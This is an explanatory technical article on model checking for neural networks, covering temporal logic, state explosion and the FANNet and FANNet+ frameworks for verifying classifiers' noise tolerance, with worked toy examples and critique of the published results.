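# Model checking for deep neural networks: state-space reduction and input segmentation

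## Model checking, neural networks and the meaning of a verdict

Model checking is an automatic way to find out whether a system can ever break a stated rule. An engineer describes the system as a set of states with the possible moves between them, and writes the rule as a logical formula. A program called a model checker then searches the states for a violation and, if there is one, returns the run that leads to it. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France independently published the founding papers in 1981 and shared the 2007 Turing Award. Their award lecture, *Model Checking*, lists circuits, communication protocols and device drivers among the uses of model checking.

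A trained neural network looks like an odd candidate for this treatment, since it is a fixed piece of arithmetic: numbers go in, numbers come out. But the question that matters about it has the same form. Is there any input, in some range that we care about, for which the output is wrong? Naseer, Hasan and Shafique (2023), in *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation*, describe their earlier framework, FANNet, as to their knowledge the first attempt to answer it with a model checker. (The phrase "neural model checking" also names the reverse practice, in which networks help to verify hardware, as when Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, train networks to serve as proof certificates for circuit designs.)

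### A transition system, checked by hand

The usual model is a transition system, also called a Kripke structure. It consists of a set of states, a subset of possible starting states, a relation that lists the allowed moves between states, and a labelling that gives the basic facts true in each state. For example, the states of a water tank with a drain valve could be labelled with two facts, *high* (the water level is high) and *open* (the valve is open).

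| State | Facts that hold | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| s0 (initial) | none | s0, s1 |
| s1 | high | s2 |
| s2 | high, open | s2, s3 |
| s3 | open | s0 |

Rules about such a system must refer to time, and temporal logic does this with a few operators. X φ ("next") is true if φ holds in the next state. G φ ("always") is true if φ holds in the current state and every later one. F φ ("eventually") is true if φ holds in the current state or some later one.

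A sensible rule for the tank is G(high → X open), which means that whenever the level is high, the valve is open one step later. Only s1 and s2 carry the label *high*, so only their successors matter. From s1 the system can only go to s2, where the valve is open. From s2 it can stay or go to s3, and the valve is open in both. The rule therefore holds on every run. There are infinitely many runs, each infinitely long, but checking them all only required looking at four states.

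If we add a fault that lets the valve close too early, as a move from s2 to s0, the rule fails. The path s0, s1, s2, s0 is the counterexample, a concrete run that an engineer can replay.

The rule F open fails even without the fault, because the system may stay in s0 forever. The counterexample has to be a loop, since the valve could still open after any finite stay in s0. Rules like the first, which require that something bad never happens, are called safety properties, and rules like F open, which require that something good eventually happens, are called liveness properties.

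### State explosion, and three ways to search

The check above was explicit-state model checking, which lists the states and visits them one by one. Emerson and colleagues consider the basic version adequate for systems with about 10⁶ states, but a counter of n bits has 2ⁿ states, so a 32-bit counter has more than four billion. A system of n processes with m states each may have mⁿ states. This growth is called state explosion, and Clarke, in his part of the lecture, calls it the major problem of the field. Under standard assumptions of complexity theory, no method avoids it in the worst case, and most of the progress has come from exploiting the structure of particular systems.

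Symbolic model checking exploits structure by describing sets of states with formulas. Over a hundred bits, the formula "the first bit is 0" picks out 2⁹⁹ states without listing any. In 1987 Kenneth McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, saw that binary decision diagrams, a compact graph form for Boolean formulas, could represent whole transition systems this way. The method soon handled examples with more than 10²⁰ states, and later refinements handled more than 10¹²⁰. But these figures reflect the regularity of circuits and protocols, and some functions have no compact diagram. Clarke's example is the middle output bit of a multiplier. Giacobbe and colleagues report that the diagrams scale badly on complex arithmetic, which suggests they will do poorly on neural networks, since these consist almost entirely of arithmetic.

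Bounded model checking gives up the search for all runs and asks only about runs of a fixed length k. It encodes the question as one logical formula, satisfiable exactly when a violating run of that length exists, and hands it to a solver. In 1999 Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, introduced the idea with a three-bit shift register. Each step moves the bits along by one place and should feed in a 0, so that after three shifts the register is empty. The designers of the example planted a bug: the register feeds in a 1. The rule is F(x = 0), "the register is eventually empty", and the formula for k = 2 states that

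- x₀, x₁ and x₂ are successive contents of the register, with x₀ arbitrary;
- the register can move from x₂ back to one of the three, which closes the run into a loop;
- none of the three is all zeros.

A solver satisfies this formula by setting every bit to 1. The register then holds 111 forever, which is the counterexample. The same method works on much larger circuits. Clarke cites one with 9,510 latches, whose formula had four million variables. The solver found its shortest bug, 37 steps deep, in 69 seconds.

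(Bounded checking is itself symbolic, as the title of the 1999 paper suggests. The difference lies in the bound, not in the use of formulas.)

If the formula is unsatisfiable at depth k, a longer violation may still exist. One can raise k and search again, and in principle there is a depth beyond which no new violation can appear, but for a large system that depth is often hard to compute or too large to reach. Hardware engineers commonly accept this limit because full checks of even small circuit modules can take days. The problem mostly disappears for a plain feed-forward network, because its computation has no loops and ends after a fixed number of steps. Naseer and colleagues argue that a bounded search is therefore complete for one input at a time.

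### The network and its linear pieces

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. In the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, the input is z₀ = x, the output of the last layer is zₙ = y, and layer i computes

zᵢ = σᵢ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

Training fixes the weight matrix Wᵢ and the bias vector bᵢ. In most networks in the verification literature, the activation function σᵢ is the ReLU, max(0, x), applied to each neuron separately. The last layer often omits it. A classifier has one output per class, and its answer is usually the class with the largest output.

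Verification depends on the simplicity of the ReLU. If its argument is positive, the neuron is active and passes the value on unchanged. Otherwise the neuron is inactive and outputs zero. Once we know which neurons are active, the whole network is just a linear function of its input plus a constant.

A tiny network from Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, shows this well. It has two inputs and two ReLUs:

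f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂) + max(0, x₁ + 4x₂).

The function f is 3x₁ + x₂ when both neurons are active, 2x₁ − 3x₂ when only the first is active, x₁ + 4x₂ when only the second is active, and 0 when neither is. Each combination of active and inactive neurons is an activation pattern. Each pattern applies in its own region of the input plane, and the regions have straight edges where one of the arguments is zero.

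Two ReLUs give four patterns, and each further ReLU can double the count, so k of them give up to 2ᵏ linear pieces. A small network of 300 neurons could have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The actual number can be smaller. If both inputs of the little network are positive, for example, then x₁ + 4x₂ is positive too, so the second neuron is always active and only two of the four patterns can occur. Finding such neurons early is much of what makes verification feasible.

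### What testing leaves open

Most properties of interest have the form "if x is in the set 𝒳, then f(x) is in the set 𝒴". For the robustness of a classifier, 𝒳 might be all inputs within some small distance of a known example, and 𝒴 all outputs that rank the correct class first.

Suppose, for illustration, that x₁ ranges from 0.7 to 0.8, x₂ ranges from 0.45 to 0.55, and the little network's output must be at least 2.56. The midpoint passes, with an output of 2.75. The property fails only in a sliver near one corner that takes up about one six-hundredth of the square, and a hundred random tests would miss it about 85% of the time. A tester who sees a hundred passes has learned that violations are probably uncommon, but not whether any exist. More passing tests would make a violation seem less likely but could not rule one out, because the square contains infinitely many points (or, on a real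 computer, far too many to try). The problem gets worse for networks with more inputs.

An exhaustive search checks each piece instead of each point. Two activation patterns are possible in this square, so there are two pieces to check. Where both neurons are active, f = 3x₁ + x₂ has its minimum of 2.55 at the corner (0.7, 0.45), which violates the requirement. If the requirement is lowered to 2.5, this piece is safe. The other piece is also safe, because f = x₁ + 4x₂ never drops below about 2.57 there. The two minimisations cover every point in the square, so together they prove that the lower requirement holds throughout it, which no number of passed tests could do.

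Real verifiers cannot check 2³⁰⁰ patterns one by one, and because the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a method that is fast on all of them is unlikely to exist. Verifiers instead rule out whole groups of patterns at once, or prove bounds that hold across many pieces. The proof must still cover every input in 𝒳.

Falsification only searches for a violation. The best-known kind looks for adversarial inputs, often by following the gradient of the network's output from a correctly classified example towards a wrong answer. A falsifier can be far quicker than a verifier, and a counterexample it finds is just as valid. If it finds none, the property remains unproven, as it would after a hundred passed tests. Verification tries either to find a violation or to prove that none exists, and in practice it often starts with the quicker search for a violation. The tool NNV, in its entry to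 the 2025 competition for neural network verifiers, first tried a fixed number of simulated inputs and began its set-based proof only if none of them broke the property. Bounded model checking is verification if the bound covers every run, and falsification if longer runs remain.

### What each answer entitles a user to conclude

A solver reports whether a formula can be satisfied. Here the formula describes a violation, in which x is in 𝒳, y is the network's output for x, and y is not in 𝒴. SAT means that some assignment satisfies the formula, so a violation exists and the property is false. UNSAT means that no assignment does, so the property holds in the domain searched. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) instead uses a formula for the property itself, so the property holds when the formula is *valid*, meaning true under every assignment.

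A verifier is sound if it never reports "safe" when a violation exists. Soundness alone is a weak requirement, because a program that always answers "unknown" meets it. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always answers "safe" or "unsafe" correctly. Many fast tools are sound but not complete. They enclose the set of outputs the network can produce in a larger set that is easier to compute. If the larger set stays inside 𝒴, the property holds. If part of it lies outside 𝒴, that part may contain no output the network can produce, so the alarm may be false.

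| Answer | What follows | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| UNSAT | No input in the searched domain violates the property | The verifier being sound |
| SAT, with a counterexample | This input violates the property | Running the network on it to confirm |
| "Violated", without a counterexample | A violation exists if the verifier is complete; otherwise it may be a false alarm | The verifier being complete |
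| Unknown or timeout | Nothing about the property | – |

Timeouts are easily misread as mild reassurance. A complete verifier can answer every question "given enough time", but that could mean an hour or a year. A search that stops after two hours without finding a violation may have covered almost everything or almost nothing.

The meanings of "sound" and "complete" also vary between papers and are sometimes reversed. Sena and colleagues call a method sound if the violations it reports are real. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires both genuine counterexamples and valid proofs. Naseer and colleagues call their procedure sound because it raises no false alarms, although it searches only selected slices of the input domain. An UNSAT result from such a procedure proves only that the searched slices contain no violation, so under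 the definition used here it does not support a verdict of "safe" for the whole domain.

SAT and UNSAT also differ in how far a user must trust the tool. A user can check a SAT verdict by running the counterexample through the network, but an UNSAT verdict usually comes with nothing so easy to check. The annual competition's rules, set out in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), reflect this difference. If two tools disagree, the one that answers "violated" must produce a valid counterexample, and the organisers recompute the network's output from the counterexample's input. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, a timeout earns none and a wrong answer loses 150, so a tool needs fifteen correct answers to make up for one mistake.

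That procedure catches a false "safe" only if somebody finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) points out that a soundly designed verifier can still have bugs in its code, and that if only one tool proves a property and no other can refute it, there is no ready way to test the claim. Even a flawless proof applies to the network as the verifier received it, typically with exact or full-precision arithmetic, while the deployed copy rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) presents networks built to exploit this difference and reports that they provably mislead every sound verifier known to the researchers.

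## Translating a trained network into a transition system

A model checker works on states and moves, but a trained network arrives as lists of numbers. Somebody has to translate, and any verdict is then about the translation. In 2020 Naseer, Minhas and colleagues described a procedure for this in *FANNet* (short for Formal Analysis of Neural Network). It takes a trained classifier and some labelled examples, and finds how much noise on the inputs the classifier tolerates before it gets one of the examples wrong. The fullest account comes from Naseer (2025), in *Establishing Formal Behavioral Guarantees for Trained Neural Networks*, her dissertation at TU Wien. The steps are:

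1. Extract the weights, biases, layer sizes and activation functions from the trained network.
2. Write them as a model in the input language of the model checker nuXmv.
3. Run this model on test data without noise, and compare its answers with the true labels.
4. Take one correctly classified example, the seed input, and allow noise up to some bound on its values.
5. Ask the model checker whether any permitted noise changes the class.
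6. If so, lower the bound and ask again, until no counterexample remains for any seed input.

### From weights to a model file

*Contract Based Program Models for Software Model Checking* (2025) describes nuXmv as a symbolic model checker for systems with finitely or infinitely many states. A nuXmv model constrains the initial states and the transitions, and can include "define" lines that work as macros. Support for infinite domains matters for neural networks because their weights and normalised inputs are rarely whole numbers.

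The input language, SMV, also lets a modeller leave a value unspecified. In a small example from *Formal Verification for Node-Based Visual Scripts Using Symbolic Model Checking* (2021), a switch may start on or off, and a switch that is on may turn off or stay on. The checker has to cover both possibilities in each case. FANNet models the noise this way.

Naseer and colleagues illustrate their method with a network of two inputs, three hidden neurons and two outputs, but give no weights for it. Here is one network of that shape:

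h₁ = ReLU(x₀ − x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₀), h₃ = ReLU(x₀ + x₁ − 4)

L₀ = 2h₁, L₁ = h₂ + h₃

The class is whichever of L₀ and L₁ is larger. For the seed input (3, 2) the hidden values are 1, 0 and 1, so L₀ = 2 and L₁ = 1, and the class is L₀. Suppose that noise can add either 0 or 1 to each input. A minimal SMV model (a simplification, not FANNet's own code) looks like this:

```
MODULE main
VAR
  n0 : 0..1;
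  n1 : 0..1;
DEFINE
  x0 := 3 + n0;
  x1 := 2 + n1;
  h1 := case x0 > x1 : x0 - x1; TRUE : 0; esac;
  h2 := case x1 > x0 : x1 - x0; TRUE : 0; esac;
  h3 := case x0 + x1 > 4 : x0 + x1 - 4; TRUE : 0; esac;
  L0 := 2 * h1;
  L1 := h2 + h3;
LTLSPEC G (L0 > L1)
```

The VAR lines declare the noise variables but don't assign them values. The DEFINE lines encode the network, with each ReLU written as a two-way case. The last line specifies the property that the class is always L₀. There are only four noise vectors, so we can check the property by hand.

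| Noise (n₀, n₁) | Noisy input | L₀ | L₁ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (3, 2) | 2 | 1 | L₀ |
| (1, 0) | (4, 2) | 4 | 2 | L₀ |
| (0, 1) | (3, 3) | 0 | 2 | L₁ |
| (1, 1) | (4, 3) | 2 | 3 | L₁ |

Two of the four vectors change the class, so the property fails, and either vector will do as a counterexample.

For a real network, a script writes the same kind of file with many more lines, and the translation can introduce errors. FANNet therefore first runs the model on the test data without noise. This step also removes examples that the network misclassifies, since their output is already wrong without noise. A wrong label from the model may come from the network or from the translation, so it helps to compare the model's output with the original network's too. Even if the two agree on a few dozen examples, the model could still have a wrong weight on a neuron that stays inactive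 for all of them.

### Adding noise and lowering the bound

FANNet adds noise in percentages, not in whole units as in the toy model. For a noise bound of N percent, each input xᵢ becomes

xᵢ + xᵢ · ηᵢ / 100,

where ηᵢ is a whole number between −N and N. Only then does the model normalise the input, by subtracting the mean of the training data and dividing by their standard deviation. Most work on robustness adds the noise after normalisation. Naseer objects that real noise affects the raw measurement, which seems right for sensors and laboratory instruments.

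When noise is a percentage of each input's value, "robust to 5%" can be a strong claim about one input and an almost empty one about another. Suppose one input averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of 10, and another averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1. At their averages, 1% noise moves the first by a full standard deviation and the second by a hundredth of one. An input of zero receives no noise.

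The property that FANNet checks is, in slightly simplified notation,

G X (class = true label ∨ η ∈ e).

The X operator skips the initial state, in which the network has not yet produced an answer. The set e starts empty and holds the noise vectors that earlier runs found. When the checker returns a new misclassifying vector, FANNet adds it to e and runs the check again, so the next counterexample must be different. FANNet uses the collected vectors to study bias and sensitivity, but for tolerance, a single counterexample is enough to reject a noise bound.

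To save time, a vector found for one seed input is also added to e for all later inputs. This does not affect the tolerance of the whole set, because one misclassification already rules out the current bound. But an UNSAT result for a later input then means only that no *new* vector causes a misclassification. Naseer tests the known vectors on the remaining inputs separately, and without that step the verdicts on individual inputs would be unreliable.

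The search for the noise tolerance starts with a large bound and works down. This is valid because a smaller bound allows less noise, so if no noise within 20% changes a seed input's classification, none within 10% does either. Starting high probably also saves effort, since a run can stop at the first counterexample, while proving that none exists requires covering all the noise the bound allows.

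### Five properties, defined

Here c(x) is the class the network assigns to the input x, and noise η is within the bound Δ if |ηᵢ| ≤ Δᵢ for every component i.

A network is *robust* at x against noise Δ if

c(x + η) = c(x) for every η within Δ.

Naseer and colleagues state this property for an arbitrary input x, but no useful classifier could satisfy it for every x. A classifier that outputs more than one class has inputs at the border between classes, where the slightest noise can change its answer. FANNet instead checks robustness at a list of seed inputs, and Naseer also requires the network to classify them correctly without noise.

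The *noise tolerance* is the largest Δ for which the network is robust at every seed input on the list. For the toy network with the single seed input (3, 2), we can work it out exactly. Let the noise add a to x₀ and b to x₁, where both can now be any real numbers. Close to the seed input, h₁ and h₃ are active and h₂ is not, so

L₀ − L₁ = 2(1 + a − b) − (1 + a + b) = 1 + a − 3b.

If neither a nor b may exceed δ in size, the worst case is a = −δ and b = δ, which leaves 1 − 4δ. This is positive when δ is below 1/4. At exactly 1/4 the two outputs tie, and beyond it the class changes, so the tolerance for real-valued noise is 1/4.

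A *safety* property has the general form "if x is in 𝒳, then f(x) is in 𝒴", where 𝒳 is a range of valid inputs and 𝒴 is a range of safe outputs. It has no seed input. f(x) is the vector of raw output values, because a safety property may limit those values directly. For example, L₁ in the toy network never exceeds 2 when both inputs lie between 2 and 3. Such input ranges are usually far larger than the noise around one example. FANNet could not handle them, so its successor, FANNet+, splits them up.

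*Training bias* compares classes. In the 2023 definition of Naseer and colleagues, a network is biased towards class A over class B if, for many noise vectors η,

c(x₁ + η) = A but c(x₂ + η) ≠ B,

where x₁ is an example of class A and x₂ one of class B. In the toy network, take (3, 2) as the example of class L₀ and (2, 3) as the example of class L₁. The four noise vectors from the table change the class of the first in two cases and of the second in none, so on this tiny sample the network is biased towards L₁. How many vectors count as "many" is left open. The dissertation tries to do without the word by requiring that *every* permitted noise vector misclassifies *every* example of the weaker class. This cannot be met, since zero noise is permitted too and changes nothing. Bias is best read as a statistic that one computes from counterexamples, not as a property that a model checker can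 prove.

*Input-node sensitivity* concerns a single input. Input i is insensitive at x if

c(x + η) = c(x) for every η within Δ that is zero except at i.

With noise of 0 or 1, the first input of the toy network is insensitive because (4, 2) keeps the class L₀, while the second is sensitive because (3, 3) changes it. But testing inputs one at a time can miss joint effects. Under real-valued noise of up to 0.3, the value of 1 + a − 3b is at least 0.7 when only x₀ varies and at least 0.1 when only x₁ varies, so each input is insensitive by itself. When both vary, the value can fall to −0.2, which changes the class.

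### Counting the states

Naseer and colleagues count states as follows. There is one initial state. For each of the n possible noise vectors, there is one state for each of the C classes. This makes

1 + nC states.

From the initial state the model can move to any of the nC output states, and from each output state it can again move to any of the nC, itself included. This makes

nC(nC + 1) transitions.

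The toy network has n = 4 and C = 2, hence 9 states and 72 transitions.

These counts are larger than necessary. A trained network is deterministic, so each noise vector leads to only one class. The table above therefore has four rows, not eight, and only 5 of the 9 states can occur. The SMV file above needs only four states because it computes the class from the noise with a macro instead of storing it as a separate part of the state.

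The state count does not include the hidden neurons. Each state's label contains only the class, which does not change during the hidden-layer computations, so FANNet compresses those steps into a single "jump transition". Every output state is then one transition away from the initial state, and a bounded search only has to check paths of two states.

What drives the count up is the noise. With whole-number percentages from −N to N, each noisy input has 2N + 1 possible values, and M noisy inputs have

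n = (2N + 1)^M

combinations. Naseer and colleagues report figures for a network that predicts heart disease from 13 attributes of a patient. It has three hidden layers and 622 parameters, and they applied noise only to the four attributes that vary continuously, so M = 4 and C = 2.

| Noise bound | Noise vectors | States | Transitions | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1% | 81 | 163 | about 26,000 | about 430 s (7 minutes) |
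| ±2% | 625 | 1,251 | about 1.6 million | about 13,770 s (3.8 hours) |
| ±10% | 194,481 | 388,963 | about 1.5 × 10¹¹ | about 87,800 s (24.4 hours) |

State explosion alone does not explain the times in this table. From 1% to 2%, the number of states increases about eightfold and the time 32-fold, but from 2% to 10%, the number of states increases more than 300-fold and the time only about sixfold. Basic explicit-state checkers can handle around a million states, so 163 of them should not take seven minutes. Much of the time must go to the arithmetic behind each transition, which the state count does not include. By the same formula, a network with ten times as many hidden neurons would have the same number of states, though it would surely be harder to check.

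(The papers describe FANNet as explicit-state model checking, although nuXmv is a symbolic tool. The description seems to fit the model, where every noise vector has states of its own, better than the algorithm that searches it. FANNet+ replaces the separate noise vectors with a symbol.)

### The leukaemia study

FANNet's main test case was a classifier for two types of leukaemia, acute lymphoblastic (ALL) and acute myeloid (AML). The data set has 72 samples, 38 for training and 34 for testing, each with 7,129 genetic attributes. A feature-selection method picked the five most informative genes. The network has a single hidden layer of 20 ReLU neurons and two outputs. It correctly classified all the training samples and 32 of the 34 test samples (94.12%).

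The descriptions of this network differ slightly. *Optimized SMT-based model checking for trained DNN analysis*, the code page for FANNet+, lists five inputs and 160 parameters. The dissertation describes six input nodes, which would match the 160 parameters (6 × 20 + 20 × 2) if the sixth is a constant that stands in for the biases. The 2023 paper gives 141 parameters, which would fit a network with one output instead of two. These differences don't affect the method, but the code is the best starting point for reproducing the result.

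Naseer and colleagues lowered the noise bound until nuXmv found no more counterexamples, which gave a tolerance of ±11%. The 2023 paper reports a verdict for each of the 32 correctly classified test samples at four bounds, and the totals are below.

| Noise bound | Samples that some noise misclassifies |
|---|---|
| ±11% | 0 of 32 |
| ±20% | 3 of 32 |
| ±30% | 5 of 32 |
| ±40% | 8 of 32 |

The tolerance of 11% is a minimum, set by the most fragile sample. Three quarters of the samples withstand 40% noise, and according to Naseer some withstand even 50%. For most purposes the whole table would be more informative, because it shows this spread. The counterexamples also suggested a bias towards ALL, and one input seemed insensitive to positive noise.

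For comparison, Naseer and colleagues tested the same network and samples exhaustively in MATLAB, at noise bounds from 1% to 7%. The MATLAB program built a matrix of all the noise combinations before testing each one, whereas nuXmv chose noise vectors during its search. MATLAB was much faster at every bound, but its running time and memory use grew more quickly than nuXmv's as the bound increased. Naseer and colleagues conclude that the strength of model checking is clearer for larger networks.

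The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. It varied the noise bound but not the network, and part of the memory gap comes from storing every combination in advance, which a tester could avoid by generating them one at a time. Testing every point on a finite grid is also as strong a proof for that grid as the model checker's, so the usual argument against testing does not apply here.

Testing every noise vector takes little computation for networks this small. Five inputs at ±11% give 23⁵, or about 6.4 million, noise vectors for each sample. The network needs about 140 multiplications per vector, so the full test takes about 900 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The heart-disease network at ±10% would need only about 110 million multiplications per sample, whereas FANNet took 24 hours. FANNet shows that the translation works, but for networks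 this small it offers no practical advantage over a loop that tries every vector. An advantage could come from reasoning about many noise vectors at once, or about noise whose possible values cannot all be listed.

### What a grid of whole numbers leaves unproved

Naseer calls ±11% an estimate that assumes whole-number percentages. FANNet never checked fractional noise within that bound, such as 10.5% on one gene and −3.2% on another.

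In the toy network, the real tolerance is 1/4. A search over whole units cannot find this number. At a bound of 1 it finds a misclassification, and at a bound of 0 there is no noise left, so it reports a tolerance of 0. If someone set the bound at 0.9, the only whole number within it would still be 0, and the check would pass, although noise of −0.3 and +0.3 changes the class. Percentages do better in this example. Noise of ε percent on the seed input (3, 2) leaves a worst-case margin of 1 − 0.09ε, so the real tolerance is 11⅑%, and FANNet's search would report 11%. (The resemblance to the leukaemia result is a coincidence.)

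The toy network is well behaved, however, because the worst noise always sits at a corner of the permitted box, and the grid includes the corners. This need not be so. Consider a network with one input x, a constant output L₀ = 1, and

L₁ = 4 · ReLU(x) − 8 · ReLU(x − ½).

As x grows from 0, L₁ rises to 2 at x = ½, falls back to 0 at x = 1, and keeps falling. Adding whole-unit noise to the seed input x = 0 never changes the class, however large the noise bound, but every x between ¼ and ¾ gives the wrong class. A violation can therefore lie entirely between grid points even in a network with only two ReLUs, and real networks have many more.

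A finer grid narrows the gaps between noise values but does not close them, and it takes much more computation. In steps of 0.1%, the leukaemia network at ±11% has 221⁵ noise vectors, about 5 × 10¹¹, which is some 80,000 times as many as in steps of 1%. The direct way to cover all real-valued noise is to reason about the network's linear pieces. The nuXmv language allows infinite domains, so the restriction to a grid comes from the way FANNet lists the noise vectors one by one.

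Even a proof for real-valued noise would apply only around the tested samples. The leukaemia result covers small regions around 32 patients' samples and provides no formal guarantee for a 33rd. As a rough statistical estimate, if the next correctly classified patient comes from the same population, the chance that their sample is more fragile than all 32 is at most 1 in 33, or about 3%. This estimate does not extend to patients from another hospital or measurements from another machine. The ±11% also leaves out the two test samples that the network misclassified without noise, and those errors matter at least as much to a patient as the ones that noise might cause.

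## Merging states by treating input noise symbolically

FANNet's model grows with the noise bound because every noise vector has output states of its own. In FANNet+, the successor framework of 2023, Naseer and colleagues replaced the list of noise vectors with a symbol. The noise is now a variable without a fixed value, and the model has one output state per class, whatever noise led to it. This makes

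1 + C states and C(C + 1) transitions,

where FANNet had 1 + nC states and nC(nC + 1) transitions. The toy network with noise of 0 or 1 goes from 9 states and 72 transitions to 3 states and 6 transitions. The heart-disease network at ±10% noise goes from 388,963 states to 3, and it would still have 3 at ±50%, since n no longer appears in the formula.

A second reduction removes C as well. A robustness check only tests whether the class is right, so two output states, "correct" and "misclassified", are enough for any number of classes. A classifier of the ten digits would need 3 states instead of 11. This step made no difference to the two medical networks, which each have two classes. The smaller model no longer records which wrong class the network chose, but running the noise vector through the network recovers it.

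Like FANNet, FANNet+ uses jump transitions to skip the hidden neurons. Skipping states can change the meaning of the next-state operator X, because a different state comes next. FANNet's property uses X and works only because Naseer and colleagues wrote it for the shortened model. The property in FANNet+ does not use X.

### When equal labels are enough

To justify the merging, Naseer and colleagues consider a system that can move from state Sa to either Sb or Sc and then stays there. They conjecture that Sb and Sc can be merged if and only if they have the same labels.

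The conjecture is easy to prove for these three states. A run that enters Sb or Sc repeats the same labels forever, so no temporal formula can distinguish the two states if their labels are equal. If their labels differ, merging the states would lose that difference.

But the sentence that introduces the conjecture allows merging whenever two states share a predecessor and have equal labels. That more general claim is false. Suppose that Sb and Sc are both labelled *ready*. From Sb the system can only stay in Sb, as before, but from Sc it always moves to a fourth state, labelled *error*. A system that has been ready for two steps in a row must then be in Sb, so it will never reach the error. If we merge Sb and Sc, the system can stay in the merged state for two steps and then move to the error. The merged model therefore violates the rule "after two ready steps in a row, no error follows",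 which holds in the original.

States can be merged safely only if they also have matching successors, which is the idea behind bisimulation. Each of FANNet's output states can move to every output state, so any two with the same label have the same successors and can be merged safely.

The three-state model includes a move from the initial state to "misclassified". Without its conditions, the diagram would show every network failing, and a perfectly robust network would look the same as a useless one. The two networks are distinguished by the condition on that move, which is that some permitted noise produces the wrong class. nuXmv has to keep this condition as a formula over the noise, the weights and the ReLUs. Naseer argues in her dissertation that the merging causes no false alarms because the symbolic model still contains the exact network. That seems right, but it also means that the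 count of three states applies to the diagram and not to the search nuXmv performs.

### The property, unpacked

FANNet built the noise bound into the model. FANNet+ moves it into the property:

G Φ₁ ∨ F ¬Φ₂

Φ₁ means that the class is correct, and Φ₂ means that the noise is within the bound. The property therefore requires that either the class is always correct or the noise at some point exceeds the bound. In the SMV file for the toy network, only the declarations and the last line need to change:

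```
VAR
  n0 : real;
  n1 : real;
...
LTLSPEC G (L0 > L1) | F !(n0 >= 0 & n0 <= 1 & n1 >= 0 & n1 <= 1)
```

A counterexample must make both halves false, so it is a run on which the noise always stays within the bound and the class is wrong at least once.

Because of the "eventually", a run can satisfy the property even though permitted noise has changed the class. Suppose that noise of (0, 1) misclassifies the seed input, and that a run has this noise in the first state and (0, 5), which is out of bounds, in the second. That run satisfies the property. This does no harm here, because the checker must consider every run, including the one on which the noise stays at (0, 1) forever, which violates the property.

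A feed-forward network computes its answer once, so we can fix the noise for the whole run. Φ₁ and Φ₂ then have the same truth value in every state, G and F make no difference, and the property shrinks to

Φ₂ → Φ₁,

or "if the noise is within the bound, the class is correct". This is a one-step check with no real temporal content.

(One detail needs care. In the published diagram the initial state carries no class label, so G Φ₁ would fail there at once. In the SMV file this problem does not arise, because the macros define the class in every state.)

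### Solving the toy network for all noise at once

For real-valued noise a on x₀ and b on x₁, the previous section found that the margin L₀ − L₁ is 1 + a − 3b close to the seed input (3, 2), where h₁ and h₃ are active and h₂ is not. The same formula holds on the whole square of a and b between 0 and 1, because the arguments of the three ReLUs are

- x₀ − x₁ = 1 + a − b, which is never negative because b is at most 1;
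- x₁ − x₀ = b − a − 1, which is never positive, for the same reason;
- x₀ + x₁ − 4 = 1 + a + b, which is always positive.

The network therefore keeps the class L₀ exactly when 1 + a > 3b. This agrees with the four grid points checked earlier, of which only (0, 0) and (1, 0) satisfy the inequality. The inequality also covers the points in between. For example, with a = 0 and b = ½, the outputs are L₀ = 1 and L₁ = 1.5, so the class changes.

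The main benefit of treating noise symbolically is that one inequality replaces a list of noise vectors, and the inequality stays the same length however many vectors the list contains.

### Where the work goes

Naseer and colleagues acknowledge that the new property is harder to check but argue that the reduction in states outweighs the added difficulty. The difficulty depends on how many ReLUs can be either active or inactive within the noise bound, because each one can double the number of combinations the solver has to consider. In the toy network, all three ReLUs had a fixed sign on the square, so there was only one linear piece to check.

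The leukaemia network has 20 hidden neurons, which allows at most about a million combinations of ReLU signs, compared with 6.4 million noise vectors per sample at ±11%. The heart-disease network has hidden layers of 20, 10 and 10 neurons, which allows up to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, combinations, but it has only 194,481 noise vectors at ±10%. In the worst case, the symbolic check of this network takes far more work than trying every vector. It can be faster only if most of the ReLUs keep the same sign within the noise bound, or if the solver can rule out many combinations together. Both are plausible when the noise is small. When the input range is large, fewer ReLUs keep the same sign, and Naseer and colleagues warn that the formula may become too large for the model checker. They therefore split the input domain for the aircraft networks.

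The formula can cover fractional noise, which FANNet's grid left out, but the 2023 paper doesn't specify whether the noise variable in FANNet+ is a whole number or a real one. Several details suggest whole numbers. FANNet+ gives the same verdicts as FANNet, and its tolerance for the leukaemia network is again 11%. It also collects counterexamples by excluding one vector at a time, which makes little sense for real-valued noise because the solver could always return another, almost identical vector. It is therefore safer to read the UNSAT results of FANNet+ as covering only whole percentages.

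### What changed between the two frameworks

The published descriptions of FANNet are hard to reconcile. In 2020 Naseer and colleagues said they chose nuXmv partly because it is an SMT-based symbolic model checker, meaning one that relies on a solver for logical formulas over numbers. In the workshop version of the 2023 paper, they call FANNet "SAT-based" in the introduction and explicit-state three sections later. The dissertation also uses both descriptions.

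FANNet and FANNet+ seem to use the same model checker. The 2020 paper cites the manual for nuXmv 1.1.1, and the code page, *Optimized SMT-based model checking for trained DNN analysis*, lists version 1.1.1 for FANNet+. They differ in how noise enters the model. In the pseudocode for FANNet, a loop picks one vector of whole-number percentages, adds it to the input, computes the output and compares it with the true label, so the noise already has specific values when the network starts computing. In FANNet+, the noise is still a variable at that point, and its bound is part of the property.

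"Explicit-state" describes how FANNet treats the noise, not its underlying tool. The 2023 paper mentions bounded model checking for both frameworks, so the speed-up seems to come from the new model rather than a different search method.

### Timings

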